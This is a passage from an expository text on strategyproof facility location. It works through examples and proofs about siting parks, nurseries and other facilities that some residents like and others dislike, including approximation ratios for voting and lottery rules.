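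Suppose the park can go only at 0, 1 or 4, and every resident lives between 1 and 4. Those who like the park prefer 1 to 0, and those who dislike it prefer 0 to 1. In either group, a resident can rank site 4 first, second or last, depending on where they live.

| Likes the park | Dislikes the park |
|---|---|
| 1-0-4 | 0-1-4 |
| 1-4-0 | 0-4-1 |
| 4-1-0 | 4-0-1 |

These are all six possible rankings of the three sites, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Even though the planner knows every address, a strategyproof rule that can select any of the three sites must be dictatorial.

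This changes if one of the residents, say Ann, lives at site 1. The park goes to 1 if she likes it. Otherwise everyone, including Ann, votes on whether it goes to 0 or 4. Ann has no reason to lie, because site 1 is her favourite if she likes the park and her last choice if she doesn't. The others have no reason to lie either, because they can only influence a vote between two fixed sites. The rule is also Pareto efficient, since site 1 is chosen only when it is Ann's favourite, and when the residents vote, Ann prefers either end to site 1. Ann has more power than the others, but she is not a dictator, because they can outvote her when she dislikes the park.

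Knowing more about the residents can also leave the planner with fewer options. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues describe a result by Thomson (2022) for two agents, one with a peak and the other with a dip at the same publicly known place. If the planner also knows which agent has the peak, every strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule is dictatorial.

For example, suppose Cal likes the park, Dee dislikes it, and both live at 2 on the street from 0 to 4. The planner could always build at 2, which makes Cal the dictator, or let Dee choose between 0 and 4. A vote between 0 and 4 that gives both of them influence isn't efficient. If Cal would rather have the park at 0 than at 4, Dee would rather have it at 4 than at 0, and it goes to 0, both might prefer 3.9 to 0. When types are private, averaging the homes of those who like the park also puts it at 2. But if Cal disliked the park and Dee liked it,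 Dee would get her favourite location instead, so neither of them is a dictator on the larger domain.

### Taking account of those who dislike the park

If residents care only about distance, the planner can take both likes and dislikes into account. On the street from 0 to 4, let a resident's utility be her distance from the park if she dislikes it, and 4 minus that distance if she likes it. Anastasiadis and Deligkas (2018) prove that if the planner knows everyone's location, a rule that maximizes the lowest utility is strategyproof for a single facility.

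Suppose the residents at 1 and 3 like the park and the resident at 2 dislikes it. The mean puts the park at 2, where the resident who dislikes it has a utility of 0. The lowest of the three utilities is greatest when the park is at 0.5 or 3.5. If ties go to the left, the park opens at 0.5, and the residents at 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

To see why lying doesn't help, suppose a resident could move the park from $y$ to a site $z$ that she prefers by misreporting her type. Let $v$ be the lowest true utility at $y$. The planner chose $y$ when everyone was honest, so the lowest true utility at $z$ is at most $v$. The resident prefers $z$, so she has more than $v$ there, and someone else must have $v$ or less. At $y$, all the others have at least $v$. Her false report also turns her utility $u$ into $4-u$, which makes $y$ look better for her than $z$. The lowest reported utility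 at $z$ is therefore no higher than at $y$, so the planner won't move the park to $z$ if the planner breaks ties in a fixed order.

Without the assumption about distance, a resident could gain by lying. In the example, the resident at 1 could move the park from 0.5 to 4 by saying that she dislikes it. She wouldn't want to if she cared only about distance, but she could prefer 4 to 0.5 if her preferences were merely single-peaked with a peak at 1.

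### When home isn't what matters

These rules assume that a resident's peak or dip is at her home. Öztürk and colleagues, who study disliked facilities such as garbage dumps and nuclear plants, treat the dip as private because it may be at a resident's home, her children's school or somewhere else.

Suppose the town wants to build a nursery and uses the mean rule. A parent lives at 1 but works at 3 and wants the nursery near her work. The only other resident who wants it lives at 2 and wants it near home. If the parent says she wants a nursery, it goes to 1.5. If she says she doesn't, it goes to 2, which is closer to her work, so she gains by lying. The planner could use her workplace instead if an employer's records confirmed it. If the planner had to rely on her report, she could exaggerate, as in any average of private locations.

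A resident may also want a facility near her home but not next door. She then has two favourite sites, one on each side of her home, and her preference is neither single-peaked nor single-dipped.

### Near, but not too near

Cole and Jangir (2025), in *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs*, study this case, with schools and fire stations as examples. Resident $i$ lives at a publicly known point $x_i$ and has a private preferred distance $b_i$, which is at most some bound $B$. If the facility is at $y$, her cost is

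$$\big|\,|y - x_i| - b_i\,\big|,$$

the difference between the actual distance and the one she prefers. Her favourite sites are $x_i - b_i$ and $x_i + b_i$. If $b_i = 0$, she has a single peak at home. If $b_i$ is at least the length of the street, she wants the facility as far away as possible. A preferred distance can therefore express degrees of liking and disliking.

The goal is to keep the total cost to all $n$ residents low. Cole and Jangir measure the difference between a rule's total cost and the lowest possible total, rather than the ratio, because the lowest total can be zero.

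The simplest rule places the facility at the median home. It is strategyproof because it uses no private information, and its total cost is at most $nB$ above the lowest possible. This bound holds because at least one of the best sites lies within $B$ of the median home, and moving the facility from there to the median home adds at most $B$ to each resident's cost. Such a site exists because if the facility were more than $B$ to the left of the median home, at least half of the residents would have both of their favourite sites further right, so the planner could move the facility right without raising the total cost.

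The second rule, Median-Plus, also uses the reported distances. For each resident who lives at the median home or to its left, the planner takes her favourite site on the right, $x_i + b_i$. For each resident who lives further right, the planner takes the one on the left, $x_i - b_i$. The facility goes to the median of these sites. In the following example, the median home is at 50 and the median of the sites is 30.

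| Home | Preferred distance | Site used by the rule | Cost at 30 | Cost at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 30 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

The total cost is 20 at 30, the lowest possible, and 120 at 50.

A resident with two favourite sites could have a reason to lie. The resident at 50 would be happiest with the facility at 20 or 80, and the honest outcome is 30, so she would like to move it left to 20. She can't, because whatever distance she reports, the rule uses only a site at her home or to its right.

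In general, take a resident who lives to the right of the median home, for whom the rule uses $p = x_i - b_i$. If the facility is at $p$, she already has one of her favourites. If it is to the left of $p$, she can only move it further left, away from both favourites. If it is to the right of $p$, she can only move it further right, and never past her home, because she can't report a negative distance. This moves it further from $p$, which is her closer favourite as long as the facility is to the left of her home. The same argument works in mirror image for the other residents.

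Median-Plus never has a higher total cost than the median home. When the facility is at the median home, each resident's cost equals the facility's distance from the site that the rule uses for her. Median-Plus chooses the median of those sites, which minimises the sum of these distances. If a resident's other favourite is closer to the chosen location, her cost is lower than the distance from the site used for her. The total cost is therefore also within $nB$ of the lowest possible.

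Both rules do better when few people live near the median home or when preferred distances are short. If $r$ residents live within $B$ of the median home and their average preferred distance is $\bar b$, the excess is at most $2r\bar b$. With 100 residents and $B = 10$, the general bound is 1,000. If only five residents live within that distance of the median home and their average preferred distance is 4, the excess is at most 40.

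No strategyproof rule can avoid a loss that grows with $nB$. Cole and Jangir prove that every such rule without a lottery exceeds the lowest total by at least $nB/24$ in some cases. Their proof compares two situations, which we can illustrate with $B = 8$ and $m$ residents at each of three homes:

| Home | Preferred distance | Favourite sites |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 and 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 and 16 |
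| 12 | 6 | 6 and 18 |

There are $3m$ residents, so $nB/24$ equals $m$. The lowest total is $6m$, at site 2. A rule with an excess below $m$ must choose a site where the total is below $7m$, and all such sites lie between 1 and 3. If the residents at 12 claimed that their preferred distance was 4, their favourite sites would be 8 and 16, and the lowest total would be $6m$, at site 16. The rule would then have to choose a site between 15 and about 16.3.

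If the residents at 12 are honest, the facility is more than 3 units from their favourite at 6. If they all lie, it is less than 3 units from their favourite at 18, so they gain by lying together. A strategyproof rule cannot allow this, because if they switched to the false report one at a time, at least one of them would gain by switching.

Lotteries can't remove the loss completely. Even if honesty only has to minimise each resident's expected cost, the expected excess is at least $nB/300$ in some cases. For a town where people travel along a grid of streets, Cole and Jangir prove a lower bound of $nB/500$ for lotteries. Placing the facility at the median home along each axis keeps the excess within $2nB$, and a two-dimensional version of Median-Plus never does worse than that rule.

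## A dog park when attitudes are known but locations are private

A town with a register of dog owners may know who likes a dog park without knowing where each resident would like it to be, since a resident's peak or dip need not be at their home. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues study this case. We call residents with single-peaked preferences *likers* and those with single-dipped preferences *dislikers*. A liker can report any single-peaked preference and a disliker any single-dipped one, but neither can report a preference of the other type.

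Their theorem describes every strategyproof rule for this domain. The planner first decides which sites the rule may select. She then asks the likers which of these sites they like best, and their answers produce a shortlist of one site or two neighbouring ones. If the shortlist has one site, the park goes there. If it has two, she asks the dislikers which of the sites the rule may select they like least, and a vote decides between the two shortlisted sites.

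If nobody dislikes the park, the vote never takes place and the rule is a generalised median, as it is for a school. If nobody likes it, the shortlist is always the same and the rule is either constant or a vote between two sites, as it is for a prison.

### The likers' shortlist

Two sites are *neighbours* if the range contains no site between them. The planner lists the sites in the range from left to right and places each pair of neighbours between its two members. For a range of 1, 2 and 3, the order is

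$$1,\ (1,2),\ 2,\ (2,3),\ 3.$$

A generalised median then picks one position in this order. As with a school, the planner stops at the first position whose list contains the coalition of residents with peaks there or further left, except that only likers count. A liker's peak here is her favourite site in the range, even if she would prefer a site outside it.

In the paper's example, the park can go anywhere from 1 to 2, or to 3 or 4. There are three likers, and only their number matters:

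| Position | Likers needed there or further left |
|---|---|
| any site from 1 to 2 | 2 |
| (2, 3) and 3 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 0 |

If the peaks are 1, 1.5 and 4, the planner counts one liker until she reaches 1.5, where she counts two. The park goes to 1.5, and the dislikers have no say. If the peaks are 1, 3 and 4, she has counted only one liker by site 2, but one is enough at the next position, so the shortlist is (2, 3). If all three peaks are at 4, she counts no likers before she reaches (3, 4). That position requires none, so the shortlist is (3, 4).

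Under this rule, site 4 can win only through a vote. The planner could instead have let it win only without a vote, or either way. She could also have left out the pair (2, 3). These choices give six possible sets of shortlists for this range. Every other site must be able to win without a vote.

Moulin's theorem about medians doesn't cover this first step, even though only likers take part in it. The theorem requires likers to have fixed single-peaked preferences over the positions, including the pairs. But a liker with her peak at 2 prefers the shortlist (2, 3) to site 3 alone only if the dislikers would choose 2 from the pair, so how she ranks shortlists depends on other people's preferences. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that the first step is still a generalised median.

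### The vote

When the shortlist has two sites, the planner already knows how every liker ranks them and lacks only the dislikers' preferences. A liker with her peak at 2 or further left prefers 2 to 3, and one with her peak at 3 or further right prefers 3 to 2. No peak lies between 2 and 3 because the sites are neighbours in the range.

As for a prison, the left site wins if some decisive coalition supports it. The planner chooses these coalitions for each pair, subject to two conditions:

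- Every decisive coalition contains at least one disliker.
- For each smallest group of likers whose peaks can lead to the pair, some decisive coalition consists of exactly those likers and one or more dislikers.

The two conditions ensure that either site can win the vote. If likers could secure the left site by themselves, the right site could not win whenever their peaks led to the pair. If the second condition failed, the left site might be unable to win.

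The example also has three dislikers. For the pair (2, 3), a decisive coalition consists of one liker and two dislikers. Suppose the likers' peaks are 1, 3 and 4 and the dislikers' dips are 1, 3 and 3. The liker at 1 and the two dislikers with dips at 3 prefer site 2, so the park goes to site 2. If the dips were 1, 1 and 3, only one disliker would prefer site 2, and the park would go to site 3.

The paper uses the same coalitions for the pair (3, 4), but this violates its second condition. The pair comes up only when all three likers have their peaks at 4. None of them prefers 3, so a coalition that includes a liker can never form to support it, and site 3 can never win. The rule works if any two dislikers can secure site 3. With dips at 1, 2 and 4, only the disliker with a dip at 4 prefers 3, so the park goes to 4. With dips at 1, 4 and 4, two dislikers prefer 3, so the park goes there even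 though all three likers want it at 4.

The planner must ask a disliker which *available* site she likes least, not where her dip is, because someone whose dip is at 2.4 may prefer either 2 or 3. If she says 3 is the worst site in the range, the planner knows she prefers 2. The question has no clear answer if she likes 2 and 3 equally, as she would if her dip were at 2.5 and she cared only about distance. The theorem assumes that nobody is ever indifferent, and Gallo notes that it is unclear whether the two steps would still work without this assumption.

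### Why nobody gains by lying

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues show that every strategyproof rule on this domain is also group strategyproof, using a general theorem by Barberà, Berga and Moreno. We can also check directly that no individual or group can gain by misreporting under a two-step rule.

Suppose the park goes to $y$ when everyone is honest, and some residents lie together to move it right, to a site they all prefer. The likers among them have peaks to the right of $y$. There are two cases.

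- The shortlist was $y$ alone, or $y$ and its neighbour on the left. The planner had enough likers to stop there without counting any of the liars. Their lies can't reduce that number, so she stops there or earlier, and the park doesn't move right.
- The shortlist was $y$ and its neighbour $z$ on the right. Again the planner stops there or earlier, so the lies can move the park right only if the shortlist stays the same and $z$ wins the vote. But the liars all prefer $z$, and their honest reports already counted them on its side. Lying can only add support for $y$.

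The same argument with left and right swapped covers moves to the left. A single resident is a group of one, so the rule is strategyproof.

### Why two sites, and why neighbours

The proof that no other rules work starts from what the planner learns from a peak. In *The structure of strategy-proof rules*, Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz describe single-peakedness as conditional knowledge. For sites 1, 2 and 3, the planner knows that if a liker prefers 1 to 2, then she prefers 2 to 3. Her peak shows whether she prefers 1 to 2, so once the planner has asked for it, the planner knows how she ranks certain pairs of sites. The same is true of dips. A planner who has all the peaks and dips is in the same position as one who knows everyone's address and has asked who likes the park, and at most two sites can remain.

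The harder part is to show that the dislikers' dips can't affect which two sites remain. Suppose that sites 2 and 6 remain when a disliker reports a dip at 4, and that she could sometimes get site 1 by reporting 5. If her dip is at 4, she might prefer 1 to both 2 and 6, and would then lie. So reporting 5 can lead only to sites from 2 to 6. Now suppose it leads to 3 or 6. If her dip is at 5, she could sometimes get 2 by reporting 4, and she might prefer 2 to both 3 and 6. Neither pair can extend beyond the other, so the two pairs must be the same. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues extend this argument to dips outside the pair. If only one site remains once all the peaks and dips are known, the dislikers can still switch between two sites by reporting different dips. They can't reach a third, because with the likers' reports fixed they face the same problem as residents choosing a site for a prison.

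To see why the two sites must be neighbours, suppose there is one liker, Cal, one disliker, Dee, and three sites at 1, 3 and 4. Suppose also that a strategyproof rule can select any of the three, and that Dee chooses between 1 and 4 when Cal reports a peak at 4. We can then work out what must happen when Cal reports a peak at 3 instead.

If Dee prefers 1 to 4, the park goes to 1 when Cal reports 4. If Cal's true peak is 4, site 1 is his last choice, so he would report 3 if that put the park anywhere else. The park must therefore also go to 1 when he reports 3.

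If Dee prefers 4 to 1, the park goes to 4 when Cal reports 4. When he reports 3, it can't go to 1, because Cal might have the ranking 3-4-1 and would then report 4 instead. That leaves 3 and 4. If Dee's ranking is 4-1-3, she could get site 1 by pretending to prefer it to 4, so the rule can't choose site 3, which she likes least, and must choose 4.

Cal's report of 3 can therefore lead to 1 or 4, depending on Dee. At most two sites can remain after he reports his peak, so reporting 3 never leads to 3. Reporting 4 doesn't either. If reporting 1 ever did, Cal would report 1 when his peak was at 3. So the rule never selects site 3, which contradicts the assumption that it can select all three sites.

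### Counting likers and dislikers

A planner who wants to treat residents equally can't make these rules fully anonymous, because if a liker and a disliker swapped preferences, each would have a preference the domain doesn't allow them. Gallo, in a preliminary draft, therefore requires only that the outcome stay the same when two likers or two dislikers swap preferences.

The first step is then a median with phantoms, one more than the number of likers. A phantom can stand on a single site or on a pair of neighbours, and a pair reaches the shortlist only if a phantom stands on it. One phantom must be at the left end of the range or on the pair that includes it, and another must be at the right end or on its pair. Otherwise the rule could never select the end sites. The rule in the earlier example has phantoms at 1, 1, (2, 3) and (3, 4). With peaks at 1, 3 and 4, the seven positions in order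 are

$$1,\ 1,\ 1,\ (2,3),\ 3,\ (3,4),\ 4,$$

and the median is the pair (2, 3), as before.

For the vote, each pair of sites has one or more double quotas, each setting a number of likers and a number of dislikers. The left site wins if its supporters meet both numbers in at least one double quota. Gallo's example has three likers and three dislikers. The range consists of 1, the interval from 2 to 3, and 4, and the phantoms are at 1, 2, (3, 4) and (3, 4). If the peaks are 1, 4 and 4, the shortlist is (3, 4). Under this pair's quotas, 3 wins if its supporters include at least two dislikers, or at least one liker and one disliker.

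| Likers who prefer 3 | Dislikers who prefer 3 | Site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 3 |

The table has no rows for two or three likers preferring 3, because if two or more likers had peaks at 3 or further left, the median would be a single site and there would be no vote. With the peaks at 1, 4 and 4, one liker prefers 3. If the dips are 2, 2 and 4, one disliker also prefers 3, and the park goes there. If the dips are 1, 2 and 2, no disliker prefers 3, and the park goes to 4.

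The planner can't merge a pair's quotas by taking the smaller number of likers and the smaller number of dislikers. Suppose the quotas are "two likers and three dislikers" and "three likers and one disliker". Two likers and two dislikers meet neither quota, but they would meet the merged quota of two likers and one disliker.

Gallo also proves that these quotas and phantoms describe the same rules as coalition lists in which only the numbers of likers and dislikers matter.

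### How little the dislikers can do

The likers can choose among all the sites in the range, while the dislikers can move the park by at most one place. This difference doesn't depend on the number of likers or dislikers. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues say the asymmetry may be surprising.

Counting each disliker as a vote for the end of the street farther from her dip, and taking the median of everyone's votes, would give dislikers more influence, but they can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose the street runs from 0 to 10, two likers have peaks at 5 and 9, and Dee has a dip at 6 and cares only about distance. The farther end for her is 0, so the votes are 0, 5 and 9, and the park goes to 5, one unit from her dip. If she claims that her dip is at 4, she counts as a vote for 10, and the park goes to 9, three units from her true dip. The median had the same flaw when the planner knew nothing about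 the residents. As in that case, letting Dee choose between the likers' peaks would give the likers a reason to lie instead.

The planner can give Dee this choice by first ruling out every site between 5 and 9. Suppose the range is 0, 5, 9 and 10, and the phantoms are at 0, (5, 9) and 10. With peaks at 5 and 9, the shortlist is (5, 9), and Dee can decide the vote in favour of 9. The liker at 5 can't change this by exaggerating, because reporting 0 leaves the shortlist the same. But the park would have to go to 5 or 9 even if both likers wanted it at 7.

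If the range is an interval, no two sites in it are neighbours, so there is never a vote and the dislikers have no influence. With a single liker, such a rule is a dictatorship. If one dog owner wants the park at 5 and 99 other residents have their dips at 5, the park goes to 5. Gaps in the range would not help these 99 people as long as 5 was in the range and was not one of its ends, because whenever all the likers have the same favourite among the inner sites, it wins without a vote.

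### Efficiency and the choice of range

A planner who wants to give the dislikers more influence can leave larger gaps in the range, but this usually costs efficiency. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues prove that a strategyproof rule can be Pareto efficient only if its range is the whole set of feasible sites or just the two ends of that set. For a street on which the park could go anywhere from 0 to 10, some of the options are:

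| Range | Farthest the dislikers can move the park | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|
| every point from 0 to 10 | 0 | yes |
| 0, 1, 2, …, 10 | 1 | no |
| 0, 5 and 10 | 5 | no |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | only if there is always a vote |

If the range includes every feasible site, efficiency follows from group strategyproofness, by the argument already used for a prison.

Suppose the range is the whole numbers from 0 to 10, all the likers have their peaks at 4.3 and all the dislikers have their dips at 3.9. The likers' favourite in the range is 4, so the park goes there, but everyone would rather have it at 4.3. Leaving out one of the ends is also inefficient. If the range doesn't include 0, everyone would prefer 0 to the outcome when all the peaks are at 0 and all the dips are at 10.

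If the range is only 0 and 10, efficiency requires that the likers' reports never settle the choice without a vote. Suppose the only liker has her peak at 4, prefers 0 to 10, and gets 0 without a vote, while all the dislikers have their dips at 0. Everyone would prefer 1 to 0. If there is always a vote, the two conditions on decisive coalitions ensure that at least one disliker is on the winning side. Any change would make her worse off, so the outcome is efficient.

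These results depend on which sites are feasible. If the town owns only eleven plots, at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, a rule that can select any of them is efficient and can still give the dislikers some influence.

### Is the imbalance acceptable?

For a nursery, it may be reasonable to let the parents decide and give the neighbours a say only in close cases, because its users need it every day and the neighbours' complaint may be mild. This arrangement is harder to defend for a football stadium, where the noise may harm someone next door much more than a shorter journey helps a fan. The rules can't take this difference into account because they use only peaks and dips, not how strongly anyone feels.

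The planner can protect dislikers before she asks any questions, for example by excluding sites next to a hospital. She can also base her choice of rule on the number of likers and dislikers, since she knows who is who. With an odd number of residents, she could use the median of the likers' peaks when likers are in the majority, and otherwise let everyone vote between the two ends of the street. Both rules are strategyproof, and so is the combination, because nobody can change the count. Both rules are also efficient. When dislikers are in the majority, they can win the vote on their own, and the likers need at least one of them to win, as efficiency requires.

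This gives the 99 residents in the earlier example what they want, but one person's attitude can greatly change the outcome. In a town of 101 residents, 50 dislikers have no influence on the site, while 51 can force it to one end of the street, even if every liker wants it in the middle.

The register's reliability also matters, because the theorem assumes that dislikers can't pass as likers. In the example with likers at 5 and 9 and Dee's dip at 6, suppose the planner takes the median of the likers' peaks, or the left one of the middle two if their number is even. The park goes to 5. If Dee could get onto the register and report a peak at 10, the median would be 9, which is farther from her dip. The less influence dislikers have, the more they could gain by passing as likers.

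### A parent and a daughter

The dictatorship result for one liker and one disliker whose peak and dip are at the same publicly known place comes from Thomson's *Where should your daughter go to college?* (2023). For example, a parent wants the daughter to study near home, and the daughter wants to get away. Using an example with colleges at 1, 2 and 3, Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues show that an efficient strategyproof rule for the two need not be dictatorial when the peak and dip are private.

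| Parent's peak | Daughter's dip | College |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

The parent gets college 1 or 2 by asking for it. If the parent asks for college 3, the shortlist is (2, 3) and the daughter chooses. She prefers 2 if her dip is at 3, and otherwise she prefers 3. The parent gains nothing by lying, since the parent can avoid the daughter's choice only by asking for 1 or 2, and neither is better for the parent than what she would choose. The rule is efficient because it can select any of the three colleges. Neither person is a dictator, because the daughter can turn a request for 3 into 2 but has no say unless the parent asks for 3.

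This doesn't contradict Thomson's result. If the planner knows that the peak and the dip are both at 1, the rule always selects college 1. If they are both at 2 or both at 3, it always selects college 2. In every case the outcome is fixed in advance, so the daughter has no influence. She has influence under the original rule only because the parent's report can pass the decision to her, and a parent whose peak is public can't make such a report.

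The example also relies on having separate sites. If the college could be anywhere on a street from 0 to 10, the characterisation would leave only two kinds of efficient rule for two people. If the range is the whole street, the parent is the only liker and therefore a dictator. If the range is just 0 and 10, there is always a vote, and the conditions on decisive coalitions imply that the daughter decides it alone. So one liker and one disliker can't share power under an efficient strategyproof rule on a continuous street, even if their peak and dip are private.

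### Ruling out one more preference

The characterisation assumes that likers may have any single-peaked preference and dislikers any single-dipped one. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues show that excluding just one ranking can make new rules possible. Their example has sites at 1, 3 and 4, one liker and one disliker, whom we can again call Cal and Dee. Cal may have any single-peaked ranking, and Dee may have any single-dipped ranking except 4-1-3.

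| Dee's ranking | Site |
|---|---|
| 1-3-4 or 1-4-3 | 1 |
| 4-3-1 | 3 or 4, whichever Cal prefers |

Dee gets her favourite site if she ranks 1 first. If she ranks 4 first, site 1 is her last choice, so she is happy to let Cal choose between 3 and 4. Cal only chooses between those two sites, so he has no reason to lie either. The rule is strategyproof and can select any of the three sites. But when Cal's peak is at 4, the park can go to 1 or 4, depending on Dee, and these sites are not neighbours.

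The earlier proof relied on the excluded ranking. If Dee could have the ranking 4-1-3, Cal might choose site 3, Dee's worst, and Dee would do better to claim that she liked site 1 best.

A planner could have a good reason to exclude Dee's ranking 4-1-3. Suppose she cares only about distance and her dip is at one of the three sites. If it is at 3, site 1 is two units away and site 4 only one, so her ranking must be 1-4-3. She would rank them 4-1-3 only if her dip were between sites, such as at 2.2. If Cal also cares only about distance and his peak must be at one of the sites, his domain loses the ranking 3-1-4, and the new rule remains strategyproof. *Domains, Ranges and Strategy-Proofness* reports similar effects when everyone is a disliker, with exact limits on how many outcomes various smaller domains allow.

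The new rule also gives Dee far more influence than the two-step rules would. When Cal wants the park at 4, Dee can move it to 1, past a site the rule could have selected.

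## One facility, liked by some and disliked by others: the cost of truthfulness

Pareto efficiency is a yes-or-no test, so when a rule fails it, the planner doesn't learn how much the residents have lost. A rule can also pass and still choose a site that suits almost nobody, such as the home of the only dog owner in a town where everyone else dislikes dogs. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed measuring the loss. The planner picks an objective, such as the smallest total distance, and looks for the strategyproof rule that guarantees a value closest to the best possible. As they describe it, economists had studied rules without money but rarely measured the quality of an outcome, while computer scientists had measured it but nearly always relied on payments.

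The *approximation ratio* of a rule is the largest factor by which its result can fall short of the best possible one. For costs, it is the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{total cost under the rule}}{\text{lowest possible total cost}}$$

over everything the residents might want. For utilities, the best total goes on top and the rule's total below. Either way, a ratio of 1 means that the rule always achieves the best result. Totals require more than rankings, so we now assume that residents care only about their distance from the facility.

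If everyone wants the facility nearby, the median has a ratio of 1 for total distance, so requiring a strategyproof rule does not increase total distance. Building at the smallest report is also strategyproof, but its ratio is $n-1$ with $n$ residents. For example, if one resident lives at 0 and 99 live at 1, the total distance is 99 under this rule and 1 under the median.

### A vote between the ends

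Now suppose some residents want the facility nearby and others want it far away, and the planner doesn't know who wants which or where anyone lives. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman (2014), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for One-Dimensional Hybrid and Obnoxious Facility Location Models*, give the example of a transit station, which people without cars want close by and car owners want far away because of the traffic it brings. Zou and Li (2015), in *Facility Location Games with Dual Preference*, give the example of a farmers' market, which offers fresh vegetables but also brings noise and rubbish. Chan and colleagues credit both pairs of authors with proposing the model independently.

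The street runs from 0 to 1. If the facility is at $y$, a disliker at $x$ has utility $|y-x|$, and a liker at $x$ has utility $1-|y-x|$. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman add the 1 because a ratio makes little sense when utilities can be negative.

Choosing the site with the highest total utility is not strategyproof. Suppose two dislikers live at 1/3 and 3/4. Their total utility is about 1.08 if the facility is at 0 and 0.92 if it is at 1, so it goes to 0. If the first disliker claims to live at 1/6, the two totals swap. The facility then goes to 1, twice as far from her actual home.

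Both papers replace this rule with a vote. Each resident votes for the end of the street she prefers, and the facility goes to the end with more votes. We can break ties in favor of 0 and count an indifferent resident as a vote for 0. The rule is strategyproof because only two outcomes are possible and a vote for one never helps the other. Zou and Li show that it is also group strategyproof.

The vote always achieves at least a third of the best total. The proof starts from the fact that a resident's utilities at the two ends add up to 1, whether she is a liker or a disliker. Everyone who voted for the winning end therefore has a utility of at least 1/2 there.

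Suppose that 0 wins. There are at least as many winning voters as losing ones, so we can pair each losing voter with a different winning voter. In one such pair, let the winner's utility at 0 be $a$, which is at least 1/2, and the loser's be $b$. Now compare this with any other site $y$. Moving the facility changes a resident's utility by at most the distance it moves, so the loser has at most $b+y$ at site $y$. The winner has $1-a$ at the far end, which is $1-y$ away from the site, so she has at most $(1-a)+(1-y)$. Together they have at most

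$$(b+y)+(2-a-y) = 2-a+b \le 3(a+b).$$

The last step holds because $a$ is at least 1/2. A winning voter without a partner gets utility at least 1/2 at site 0 and at most 1 anywhere else. Summed over all residents, the utility at any site is therefore at most three times the utility at 0. The argument for a win at 1 is symmetric.

The vote can do this badly. Suppose one liker lives at 1/2 and another at 1. The first is indifferent between 0 and 1 and counts as a vote for 0, and the second votes for 1, so the tie puts the facility at 0. The residents' utilities are then 0.5 and 0, for a total of 0.5, while a facility anywhere between their homes would give a total of 1.5. The totals are the same if the second resident is a disliker who lives at 0, because in both cases her utility from a facility at $y$ is $y$.

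### What better information would be worth

No other strategyproof rule that avoids lotteries can guarantee more than a third. A constant rule guarantees nothing, because all the residents might be dislikers who live at the chosen site. When every resident is a disliker, a strategyproof rule can choose from at most two sites. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman, building on work by Ibara and Nagamochi, show that this remains true when residents care only about distance.

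Suppose the two sites are 0 and 1, half of the residents live at each, and the rule selects 1. Move the residents at 0, one at a time, to a point just left of 1/2. Each of them still prefers 1, so the facility must stay there. If it moved to 0, the resident who had just moved could bring it back to 1 by claiming that she still lived at 0. Once they have all moved, they have a utility of just over 1/2 each, and the residents at 1 have zero. With the facility at 0, the first group would have just under 1/2 each and the second group 1 each, almost three times as much in total. The same argument works for any two sites, using the point halfway between them.

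Everyone in this example is a disliker, so the planner can't improve the guarantee by finding out who likes the facility. Knowing where people live would help more. Zou and Li prove that if homes are public and only the preference types are private, it is strategyproof to choose the site with the highest total utility, or the leftmost such site if there is a tie. If a disliker poses as a liker, her reported utility for a site at distance $d$ changes from $d$ to $1-d$. The lie makes nearby sites look better and distant ones look worse, so it can't move the facility further away from her. For the same reason, a liker who poses as a disliker can't bring it closer.

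### What a lottery adds

The planner can improve the guarantee by tossing a coin. If the facility goes to 0 or 1 with equal probability, every resident has an expected utility of exactly 1/2, because her utilities at the two ends add up to 1. No site could give her more than 1, so the ratio is at most 2. This is better than the vote's ratio, and the planner doesn't have to ask the residents anything.

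The coin does worst in two kinds of town. In one, all the residents are likers at 1/2, who would each have a utility of 1 with the facility in the middle. In the other, they are all dislikers at 0, who would each have a utility of 1 with the facility at the other end. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman improve on the coin in both cases by having the planner hold the vote and then build at the winning end with probability 12/23, at the losing end with probability 8/23, and in the middle with probability 3/23. The likers at 1/2 now expect 13/23 each, and the dislikers at 0 expect 13.5/23. The ratio in the first town is 23/13, or about 1.77, the highest for any town. A resident's vote can shift a probability of 4/23 from one end to the other but can't change the probability of building in the middle, so she has no reason to vote for the end she likes less.

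Their paper leaves open how much further lotteries can improve the ratio. They prove that no strategyproof lottery has a ratio below $2/\sqrt{3}$, about 1.15. The proof places two dislikers at about 0.27 and 0.73. Under any lottery, at least one of them has an expected distance of at most 1/2 from the facility. Suppose it is the one at 0.27. If she lived at 0, a rule with a lower ratio would have to build near the right end so often that the expected distance from 0.27 would be more than 1/2. She would therefore claim to live at 0.

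Lotteries with a ratio of 1.5 also exist for a town where everyone is known to dislike the facility, and they work even if some residents own several properties. The table lists the best possible ratios for total utility.

| What the planner doesn't know | Without a lottery | With a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Who likes the facility | 1 | 1 |
| Where residents live, if all like it | 1 | 1 |
| Where residents live, if all dislike it | 3 | between 1.15 and 1.5 |
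| Who likes it and where they live | 3 | between 1.15 and 1.77 |

A lottery can help much more on a ring road, even if everyone wants the facility nearby. Without a lottery, a strategyproof rule that can choose any point on the ring must always follow the wishes of one resident, the dictator. If she lives far from 99 neighbours who all share one location, the residents' total distance to the facility is 99 times the best possible. Cheng and Zhou report a result by Alon and colleagues that drawing the dictator at random lowers the worst-case ratio for $n$ residents from $n-1$ to $2-2/n$. In this example, the lone resident has a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn, so the expected total is 1.98 times the best possible.

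### The worst-off resident

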